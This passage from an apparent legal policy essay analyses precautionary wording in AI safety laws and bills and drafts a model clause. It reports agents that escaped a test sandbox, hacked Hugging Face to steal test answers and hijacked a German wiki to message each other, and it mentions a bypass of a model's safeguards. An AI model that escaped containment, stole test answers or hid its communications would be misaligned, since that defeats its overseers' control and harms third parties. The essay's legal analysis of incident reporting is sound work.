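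The sample is also small, and Garnett and Parsons chose the cases by judgement to illustrate a range of issues. They suggest that a different choice of cases probably explains why an earlier critic, Ragnar Löfstedt, found the courts less consistent. The selection of cases is a more serious weakness than the funding. Syngenta, a pesticide maker, paid for the research, and a finding that courts demand firm evidence would have suited it, but according to Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle*, the company insisted that the researchers have "complete academic freedom".

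Ferri's review, the most recent of these, also relies on influential judgments and case studies. A proper test of the second and third premises would need to compare differently worded clauses while keeping the court and the subject the same, and none of these studies does that.

### Rival explanations

The standard of review explains many results regardless of the clause's wording. Judges who look only for manifest errors would usually uphold either a ban or a refusal to ban in the same case. RECIPES found that EU courts mostly review procedure when the precautionary principle is at issue. Among the rulings it analysed, only one individual applicant had invoked the principle and won, in the fipronil case. A review of Alessandra Donati's book *Le principe de précaution en droit de l’Union européenne* reports a similar conclusion, that the Court of Justice allows "a large flexibility" in applying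 the principle. However, deference explains who wins better than it explains what a clause comes to mean. The *Pfizer* court was deferential but still added a rule against acting on hypothetical risks.

The forum's mandate probably matters as much. RECIPES observes that WTO dispute bodies have accepted precaution as relevant but have continually refused to apply it in favour of trade restrictions. Those bodies also apply a different text, so comparing the WTO with the EU cannot separate the effect of the mandate from that of the wording. Garnett and Parsons's four judgments are more revealing, because the Commission won all of them. It won once when defending its own ban on British beef, and three times when opposing stricter national rules, on fruit juice in Denmark, fortified foods in the Netherlands and mineral wool in Germany. This pattern would result if the court favoured common EU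 rules, but also if it accepted weaker evidence when people may die, since only the beef case involved a severe potential harm.

*Decoding green justice* (Behrer and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to classify Indian environmental rulings and found that about 35% favoured the environment, with notable differences between courts and types of case. This fits the view that the forum affects the outcome, but the method was only about 70% accurate, and the courts may differ because they hear different disputes.

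Rules on who may sue determine which questions judges get to answer. After *Blaise*, the weedkiller activists' case, ClientEarth remarked that it was still easier to reach the EU courts on environmental matters by breaking the law than by suing directly. A company can much more easily challenge an EU ban on its product. As a result, EU judges have often had to explain what regulators may do and less often what they must do, and stronger verbs in the treaty would not have changed this. The pesticide rulings of November and December 2025 also suggest that access to the courts matters. Environmental groups won them by challenging the Commission's refusals to review its own decisions, and the words they relied on had been in the regulation since 2009.

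Legal culture is the hardest of these explanations to test, because almost any unexplained difference can be attributed to it. RECIPES studied Denmark, Italy, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Norway, partly to cover diverse legal and regulatory environments, according to its longer report, *Taking stock as a basis for the effect of the precautionary principle*. National legislation in all five countries mentioned the principle without defining it, yet they used it in different ways and on different topics, such as shale gas in Bulgaria and climate change in the Netherlands. But legal culture cannot explain why courts in South Australia and Victoria disagreed about the meaning of "threat".

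Judges also seem more comfortable with precaution in some subjects than in others. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, applicants argued that the EU's bank resolution authority had acted too late and breached a principle derived from environmental precaution. The University of Birmingham's *Is litigation driving a "financial" precautionary principle?* (2025) describes the General Court as "rather evasive" about whether the principle could apply.

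The available science often settles a case whatever the clause requires. The residents in *Telstra* lost because the experts found no plausible threat, and they would probably have lost under any of the clauses compared here. Garnett and Parsons also found that authorities tended to require less evidence when the threat to human health was severe. A court could therefore look more precautionary only because its case involves a more severe threat.

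Political pressure affects agencies most clearly, as EPA's reversal on greenhouse gases shows, but it can also influence the surrounding debate. In 2013 the European Risk Forum, a group of multinational companies and trade associations, proposed an "innovation principle" for EU regulation. EU governments endorsed the idea in 2016, and in 2017 the Commission began using it to assess new legislation. According to RECIPES, no EU legislation contained the principle as of March 2020. Supporters say it guards against relying too heavily on precaution, while opponents fear it will weaken the precautionary principle without any change to the treaty.

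### What is left for the wording

Together, these rival explanations show that the third premise does not hold in general. The best remaining evidence that wording affects outcomes comes from single tribunals that dealt with two different texts, because the forum, the culture and usually the standard of review stay the same. One example is the Seabed Disputes Chamber's treatment of "capabilities". Another is the Court of Justice's treatment of Italy's bans on MON 810 maize. The court rejected a ban under the emergency procedure in 2017 and upheld a later one in 2026, after legislators had added a new procedure.

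The result could be credited to the politics behind that amendment, but the political pressure took effect by changing the wording. Outcomes can also influence wording. Congress reworded the Clean Air Act after the *Ethyl* decision, so the outcome came before the words, contrary to the second premise.

All this evidence is also limited because the rulings are not a random sample. Lawyers and scholars remember them largely because they changed something, so drift looks more common than it probably is. People also tend to litigate when they disagree about what a text requires. A farmer caught spraying 20 metres from a stream has little to argue about if the law forbids spraying within 50 metres, but can dispute the meaning of a law that forbids spraying "near" a stream. Court records therefore over-represent ambiguous texts and leave out many clear ones that worked, which probably makes wording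 look less effective than it is.

The table grades each feature of a clause with these problems in mind. "Strong" means one tribunal treated two wordings differently and attributed the difference to the wording. "Moderate" means a court relied on the wording but another explanation fits about as well, or the evidence comes from a single law. "Weak" means similar wording has led to conflicting results.

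| Feature | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A precise, demanding trigger narrows the clause. A missing one permits more precaution, but courts tend to add a minimum level of evidence. | Moderate. *Fidenato* (2017) turned on "evident" and "serious", but protecting common EU rules explains it too. |
| Qualifiers | They narrow the clause, but may become factors to weigh once courts rely on a broader duty. | Strong where a binding text cites them, as in the 2011 seabed opinion. Weak elsewhere. |
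| Definition | No consistent direction. Leaving it out lets courts and agencies supply the content. | Weak. India's court amplified a defined principle, and EU courts both amplified and narrowed an undefined one. |
| Command | "May" protects regulators who act but rarely compels them. "Shall" makes a duty easier to enforce. | Moderate. Rules on standing and review have similar effects, and the International Court of Justice read "will" as a duty. |
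| Burden of proof | Placing it on the developer amplifies precaution. Silence can lead to either result. | Moderate for express rules, such as those on EU pesticide approvals. Weak for silence. |
| Expiry | It amplifies precaution by forcing a new decision, unless extensions become routine. | Moderate. The evidence comes mostly from one EU regulation. |
| Relation to other law | Binding words that adopt a principle give it force. Obligations under other treaties can narrow what a permission is worth. | Strong for adoption by reference. Moderate for trade treaties, where the forum changes along with the text. |

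## Precautionary wording in AI laws and bills

Legislators have written caution into the main AI safety laws through definitions of risk, duties on developers and powers to stop a model, rather than in a sentence like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. How precautionary these laws are therefore depends on the meaning of words such as "foreseeable", "unreasonable" and "imminent", which courts have hardly begun to interpret in AI cases.

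### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its most precautionary duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society, for example on health, security or fundamental rights.

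"Reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act requires less than proof, as does "may reasonably be anticipated" in the US Clean Air Act. "Significant" is a lower threshold than "serious or irreversible". The EU AI Act does not specify what makes an effect foreseeable, so a provider could argue that only test results count, and the Commission could argue that forecasts count too.

The EU AI Act's threshold of "high-impact capabilities" is unusual because it rises as models improve. The Act defines the term as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. If a model released in 2025 can help an amateur make a pathogen, and much better models exist by 2027, the provider could argue that the old model no longer meets the definition, although it is as dangerous as before.

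A second rule works in the opposite direction. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and more models pass that fixed threshold every year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold. They asked the Commission either to update it or, without any change to the law's text, to narrow the duties in practice by announcing that it would enforce them only for risks specific to the frontier.

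Under Article 55, companies "shall" assess and mitigate possible systemic risks and report serious incidents. The wording on stopping a model is milder. Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it may request safety measures where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The word "substantiated" is similar to the requirement in *Pfizer* for adequate scientific support. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that the office could now demand access to models and that fines could reach 3% of global turnover, but that the unit responsible had 36 people.

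In July 2026 legislators postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems but left its duties on systemic risk in force. For systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved back a year to August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Late work by authorities also delayed the EU's pesticide reviews, but the Commission extended those approvals one by one, while legislators changed the Act's dates in a public vote.

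The same amendment changed one of the tests for whether an AI system is high-risk. A system can qualify if it is a "safety component" of a product, and the original definition included components whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". According to Recital 7 of the amendment, that definition is too broad, and whether a component has a safety function depends on the system's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider". This gives providers certainty, but also some influence over whether the stricter duties apply to them.

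### California and New York

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to "take reasonable care" to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of such harm. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" are terms from negligence law, where judges and juries decide case by case how much care a danger requires. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, even a small chance of mass death could be an unreasonable risk, but a judge who followed the benzene ruling might first require evidence that the risk was significant.

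Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill targeted models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not ban the release of models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must occur in one of several listed ways, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. Developers must report "critical safety incidents". Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow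 it, but a company can largely comply by writing an undemanding plan and keeping to it.

The figures in SB 53, though seemingly immune to reinterpretation, can be used to resolve disputes only about harm that has already happened. If a developer doubts that its model could kill 51 people and a regulator fears that it could, they are disagreeing about whether the risk is "foreseeable" and "material".

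SB 53 requires a yearly official recommendation on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. That review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", which are more likely to cause disputes.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provision before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to more closely follow California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, politicians removed the words "unreasonable risk" before any court could interpret them.

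### Hawaii's "affirmative proof"

Hawaii's SB 2572, a 2024 bill that did not pass, named the precautionary principle. Its findings said the principle places the burden of proof on innovators and requires regulation of substantial possible risks even when the evidence is speculative, which is close to the maximal version on Bourguignon's scale. Its operative provisions would have prohibited deploying an AI product in the state until someone gave a new state office "affirmative proof" of its safety.

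Of these texts, the bill had the clearest burden of proof but the least developed trigger. It covered AI products in general, so a spam filter would have needed the same kind of proof as a system that designs viruses. It also left open how much proof was enough. A court would probably have had to set a minimum level of risk, as the US Supreme Court did for benzene, with no say from the legislators.

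### "Imminent": the proposals in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let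 Washington block?* (2026).

Anthropic's draft reportedly uses California's harm threshold, but the word "imminent" makes its trigger much narrower. US hazardous waste law similarly allows action where waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". The Supreme Court held in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996) that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. On that reading, a judge could block a model that could already help build a weapon, even if nobody had yet asked it to. But the waste law also includes the words "may present", which lower the evidence required, and the reported terms of Anthropic's draft have no equivalent. A developer could argue that a model still under test threatens nobody yet. By the time the danger was plainly imminent, users might already have the model, or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might be on the internet.

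Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D). Hashim also argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That could happen if a court treated the new power, which has strict conditions, as the only one the government had. In *Fidenato*, similarly, Italy could not use a general principle to avoid the conditions of a specific emergency power.

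Blocking a product before release is a severe measure, and requiring a judge's approval protects companies from officials who act for political reasons. These concerns support a demanding test, but they justify judicial review better than they justify the "imminent" standard. Legislators could have kept judicial review but required the government to show only a substantial risk.

The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to do that without a "rigorous" federal law, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. After the leak, safety advocates complained that the bill would protect dangerous models, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.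 Congress has passed neither text. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Text | Harm | Evidence | Command | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | "Significant impact" on the EU market | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Providers "shall" assess and mitigate; Commission "may request" withdrawal | Provider assesses; Commission must substantiate its concern |
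| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | "Unreasonable risk" | No release; "reasonable care" | State proves a violation |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents | State proves a violation |
| Hawaii SB 2572 (not passed) | No minimum | None needed for the ban to apply | No deployment without approval of safety evidence | Developer gives "affirmative proof" |
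| Anthropic's draft | As in SB 53 | Foreseeable and imminent | Court may block a model | Government persuades a judge |

### Was the Hugging Face breach a "serious incident"?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after that disclosure.

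Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

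The breach does not fit any of these easily. Nobody was hurt. The Act requires disruption to critical infrastructure to be serious *and* irreversible, whereas the wording in the Rio Declaration is "serious or irreversible". Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was hardly irreversible. Harm to property is easier to argue, because Hugging Face had to spend money on its response. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems considers factors such as how permanent the damage is. Stolen credentials can be replaced, which weakens the argument for permanent damage.

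The best argument that the breach must be reported relies on fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the breach could qualify if the agents reached personal data and someone thereby infringed data protection law. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customer or partner data. On this reading, the duty to report depends on what data was stored on the server, and the same escape and attack would not count if the agents had found only non-personal data, such as weather records.

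Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason for concern is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. If the unreleased model had been the only one to escape, OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply. The Commission could answer that Article 55 also covers risks from "development", but that article presupposes a model that meets the definition.

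Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise to report "a serious cybersecurity breach", expressly including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident contains no such category. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail, and Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code is meant to help companies meet existing duties without extending them. A company could therefore argue that the five-day rule only sets a deadline for cyberattacks that already cause one of the four harms in the Act's definition. That argument is sound on the text, though it would make the cyberattack category largely redundant.

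Practice may settle the matter before a court does. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a report on an incident in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to send each other messages. That incident happened in the spring, and the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no official report on a third incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office will have broadened the definition if it comes to treat all such escapes as reportable, or narrowed it if it lets some go unreported.

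The AI Office can also ask for information directly. Stegmüller reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that it demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in cybersecurity tests. This power makes the definition less important once the regulator knows about an incident, but it does not help with incidents unknown outside the company, which are the main reason for a reporting duty.

American law has the same gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".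 Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all of them, especially the one on catastrophic risk.

They may be slightly too pessimistic about the last condition, since SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and the agents did escape. The word "deceptive" seems harder to satisfy. The agents broke through a barrier, which is not in itself deception, and public accounts do not show that they hid this from OpenAI.

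The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 would have handled the case better. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, as long as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The definition did not require deception, but New York dropped it when it adopted California's wording.

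Data protection law uses a simpler trigger. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a personal data breach under EU and UK law depends on a security failure that leads to, for example, unauthorised access, so it does not matter whether the attacker was human. The company can assess the harm afterwards, whereas under the AI definitions it must establish the harm, or the increased risk, before it knows whether it has to report.

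### Could EU courts read precaution into the Act?

No article of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes the precautionary principle a rule. The Act's opening lines give its legal basis as the treaty provisions on the internal market and data protection, not the environmental provisions that name the principle. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the functioning of the internal market and support innovation while ensuring "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights.

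The AI Act's internal market legal basis is not much of an obstacle to a precautionary reading. EU courts treat precaution as a general principle, derived partly from treaty requirements for a high level of protection, and the Court of Justice has already applied it to an internal market law. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), the Court upheld EU rules on electronic cigarettes, reasoning that legislators had to take account of the principle because the health risks were uncertain. If the Commission restricted a model that might help people make biological weapons, and the provider sued, the Court would probably accept precaution as part of the Commission's defence.

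Extending the principle to all the harms in the Act would be harder. The case law concerns health and the environment, where scientists can study whether a substance is dangerous. Whether a recruitment tool discriminates unlawfully is partly a legal question, and the principle does not address uncertainty about the law. It fits loss of control over a model better, since that threatens life and the uncertainty is scientific.

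Courts are also unlikely to use the principle to extend the definition of a serious incident to near misses. The definition's phrase "leads to" describes a result that has occurred, and the code of practice has a separate term, "near miss", for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. An advocate of the broad reading could cite *Waddenzee*, where the Court relied on precaution to read "likely" as covering any effect that could not be excluded. But reading near misses into the Act's definition would relax a condition that legislators had stated, which the Court refused to do in *Fidenato*. Precaution could more plausibly affect how judges interpret "serious" and "indirectly", which leave them some discretion.

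The code's recitals support a broad reading. Under one, which recognises "the important role of the Precautionary Principle" where data do not yet permit a complete assessment, companies should extrapolate from current research and adoption trends when they identify risks. Another calls for "purposive interpretation" because AI develops so quickly. In the gene-editing case the Court used a recital to narrow an exemption, but legislators had written that recital, whereas appointed experts wrote the code and companies may decline to sign it.

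The recital on trends could still matter as evidence of good practice. *Pfizer* excludes risks founded on "mere conjecture", so a provider might challenge a forecast of next year's capabilities as conjecture. The Commission could reply that leading developers had agreed to use such forecasts. That agreement would make it difficult to dismiss forecasting altogether, though it would not prove any particular forecast.

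### A Rio Declaration for AI?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No agreed text exists. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

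Like the Rio Declaration, the compact would probably be a political declaration rather than a treaty. Principle 15 acquired legal force mainly because binding mining regulations cited it and because judges connected it with states' existing duty to prevent environmental harm. The compact could acquire force in the first way if a later British statute required developers to act "in accordance with" it. Every qualifier that diplomats had added to win over reluctant governments could then become part of British law. The second way is less certain, because international law has no duty on AI as well established as the one on environmental harm.

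"Always" is also a risky word for such a text. Taken literally, a promise that humans will always keep control is broken if an agent escapes for an hour. Governments may prefer to promise "meaningful" or "appropriate" control, wording they could all sign because each could interpret it differently.

### The case against precautionary AI law

Critics argue that caution can also do harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best ones from happening. In AI, for example, a year's delay to a model that speeds up drug research could lead to deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died as a result. This is Sunstein's objection again, and it is a strong one against a law like Hawaii's, which would have delayed both harmless and beneficial products.

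The objection is weaker against the laws that legislators have passed. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not stop any model from reaching the market, and their costs come mainly from writing plans and reports. But they avoid the objection by doing little to prevent the harms they describe. A statute that could block models would have to answer the objection, for example by requiring the regulator to consider what people lose while they wait for a model.

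Another objection is that safety rules protect large companies from competitors, because OpenAI and Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluation teams that a start-up cannot. Legislators have responded with size thresholds. SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU code allows simpler compliance for smaller firms. The thresholds help, but a fixed one can catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, as the EU code's drafters feared. Incumbents can also influence the rules. Anthropic, for example, proposed terms for its own regulation in its draft, although critics mostly complained that the terms were too lenient, not that they burdened rivals.

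The best-supported objection to rules on AI is that they are brittle. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties before they applied because the technical standards were not ready. The American reporting laws may not have covered the first known case of unreleased models escaping a test and attacking another company. Those models neither deceived their developers nor caused mass casualties, which were the dangers legislators had imagined.

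Vaguer wording would not have fully solved the problem. A standard such as "reasonable care" can cover events that nobody foresaw, but companies learn what it means only after a dispute, and courts may narrow it. Arnold and Llerena propose giving a regulator limited authority to update what developers must report. A US statute would have to grant that authority expressly, because after *Loper Bright* a regulator can no longer rely on ambiguous wording for it. The proposal would also move some decisions from legislators to officials, who may be lobbied or replaced.

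Arnold and Llerena also suggest matching the trigger to the burden. Where a report takes little work, the law can require one for many kinds of incident and reserve narrow definitions for more onerous duties. This answers much of the case against precaution, because a false alarm that only produces a two-page report does little damage compared with what it may do by keeping a useful model off the market. The American laws set the threshold for a report almost as high as Anthropic's draft sets it for a ban. A law could instead require a short notice within days from a company whose model escapes its sandbox, even if a court would need far stronger evidence to take the model away.

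## A draft precautionary clause for AI, tested on one dispute

The following dispute and all its numbers are fictional. A developer plans to publish the weights of a new model, which would let anyone download it and make it impossible to recall. An outside evaluator has tested whether the model helps people with no training in biology plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Of 40 volunteers who used the model, 9 wrote a plan that experts judged workable, compared with 4 of 40 who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five.

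The regulator orders a 90-day delay so that the evaluator can run a larger trial, and the developer sues. In a second version of the dispute, the regulator receives the same report but does nothing, and a public-interest group sues before the release.

*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) describes a similar case from June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model, reportedly giving it as little as ninety minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models could already do the same things. It could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access nineteen days later, after private negotiations.

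According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models in August but had not published it by mid-October. Developers and their critics therefore had no public criteria to argue over. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects that the administration controls releases without explicit authority from Congress.

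### Plausible, significant or imminent

The regulator and the developer can accept the same trial results and still estimate the danger very differently.

| | Regulator's estimate | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model really gives this help | 20% | 2% |
| If it does, chance that someone uses it in a deadly attack within a year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Overall chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
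| Deaths in an attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 0.1 |

The risk is probably "plausible" on either estimate. A risk is plausible if there is a scientific reason to think the harm possible, and there can be such a reason even when the risk is 1 in 100,000. The trial and the experts' account of how the model helped would probably satisfy both the Seabed Disputes Chamber and Justice Preston in *Telstra*.

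"Significant" is harder to apply. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk significant. The regulator's figure is also one in a thousand, but it is the chance of an event that kills thousands, whereas Stevens was describing one exposed person's chance of dying. In a country of 300 million people, ten expected deaths give each person a risk of 1 in 30 million. A statute that uses "significant" should specify whether it means the risk to an individual or to the population.

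Whether the risk is "imminent" depends on what has to be near. If it is the attack, the regulator loses, because even its own estimate gives only a 0.1% chance of an attack within a year. Selya (2006), writing for a US appeals court in a Maine pollution case, read the hazardous waste law much as the Supreme Court had in *Meghrig*. On that reading, a carcinogen released today can be a near-term threat even if the cancers appear in twenty years. Publishing the weights next week would fit that reading. However, a court has less reason to read "imminent" so broadly if the clause lacks that law's words "may present". IMPEL, a network of European environmental regulators, includes a separate check for "sufficient likelihood" in its *Criteria to identify imminent threat of damage*, and the developer would say that likelihood is missing here.

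A numerical limit would not avoid the problem. If the statute allowed delays only for risks above 1 in 10,000, the regulator's estimate would exceed the limit and the developer's would not, so they would argue about the estimates instead, and neither estimate has much data behind it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI is not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate it. Estimates of the chance that a stranger will misuse a new model have much the same weakness.

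### Three borrowed clauses

Adapted to AI models, the three older clauses might read as follows:

- Rio-style: Where a model threatens serious or irreversible damage, the regulator shall not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
- EU-style: The regulation of AI models shall be based on the precautionary principle.
- Cartagena-style: Lack of scientific certainty about a model's potential adverse effects, due to insufficient information, shall not prevent the regulator from taking a decision, as appropriate, on its release.

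The developer's best argument under the Rio-style clause is that it removes an excuse for waiting but gives nobody the power to stop a release. If another section grants that power, the clause supports reading it broadly, as precaution did for the Canadian town that restricted pesticides. If no section does, the developer should win. Just Security makes a similar argument about US policy, predicting that courts would block mandatory permits for AI models if the permits lacked a plausible statutory basis.

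The parties would also argue over "cost-effective". Suppose the delay costs the developer $60 million and would prevent the attack if the model is dangerous. At $10 million per life, which is close to the figures US agencies use, preventing the expected deaths is worth $100 million on the regulator's estimate of ten deaths and $1 million on the developer's estimate of 0.1. The delay is therefore cost-effective only on the regulator's estimate.

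In the mirror case, the outcome depends on the regulator's written reason for not acting. If it wrote that the evidence was too uncertain to justify acting, the group should win. If it wrote that the model's medical uses justified the risk, the group probably loses, because the regulator did not rely on uncertainty. A careful official can therefore avoid the Rio-style clause by giving a different reason.

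If an EU court applied the EU-style clause, it would also apply the existing case law. The trial resembles the Danish rat experiment in *Pfizer*, so the risk is not purely hypothetical. The developer would do better to challenge the measure. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Regulators have some discretion, however, where the assessment is complex. The developer could offer to sell online access to the model, with filters, and keep the weights private for 90 days. The regulator would probably win if it had considered that option, but it might lose if it had not.

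The EU-style clause would help the group much less, because the group would have to prove, as Sweden did in the paraquat case, that the regulator had overlooked important evidence.

The Cartagena-style clause suits the regulator best because it covers "potential adverse effects" of any severity and does not mention cost. The developer could argue that information is not "insufficient", because the trial took place and experts disagree only about what it means. The regulator would answer that 80 volunteers are too few to settle the question, and it would probably win. The group would almost certainly lose, since the clause permits action but does not require it.

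### A clause drafted afresh

The following draft assumes that another part of the statute creates a regulator and requires developers to have their most capable models tested.

1. "Catastrophic harm" means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident.
2. This section applies when an accredited evaluator reports tests or scientific analysis that give reasonable grounds to believe that releasing a model would materially raise the risk of catastrophic harm. The harm need not be likely or imminent.
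3. The developer shall not release the model until the regulator decides. Within 30 days the regulator shall publish a reasoned decision, in which it may clear the release, set conditions or delay it for up to 90 days.
4. The developer shall pay for any further tests that the regulator requires, and shall let the regulator repeat them.
5. A delay lapses when its period ends. The regulator may renew it once, for up to 90 days, on new evidence. Time does not run while the developer's tests are overdue. Only a court may restrict the release for longer, if it finds that the model probably has the dangerous capability.
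6. A court shall uphold a decision if the regulator examined the relevant evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion.
7. The developer, or a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, may challenge a decision or a failure to decide. The court may read the evaluator's full report in confidence.
8. This section does not limit any other legal power over AI models.
9. Every year the regulator shall review which models need testing and how. It may change those requirements by published rule, but may not change paragraphs 1 to 8.

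### Precedents and costs

The harm threshold of 50 people comes from California's SB 53. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that policies work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and who can best prevent it. The drawback is that the draft does not cover a model that might kill 40 people, or one that might cause enormous damage without injuring anyone.

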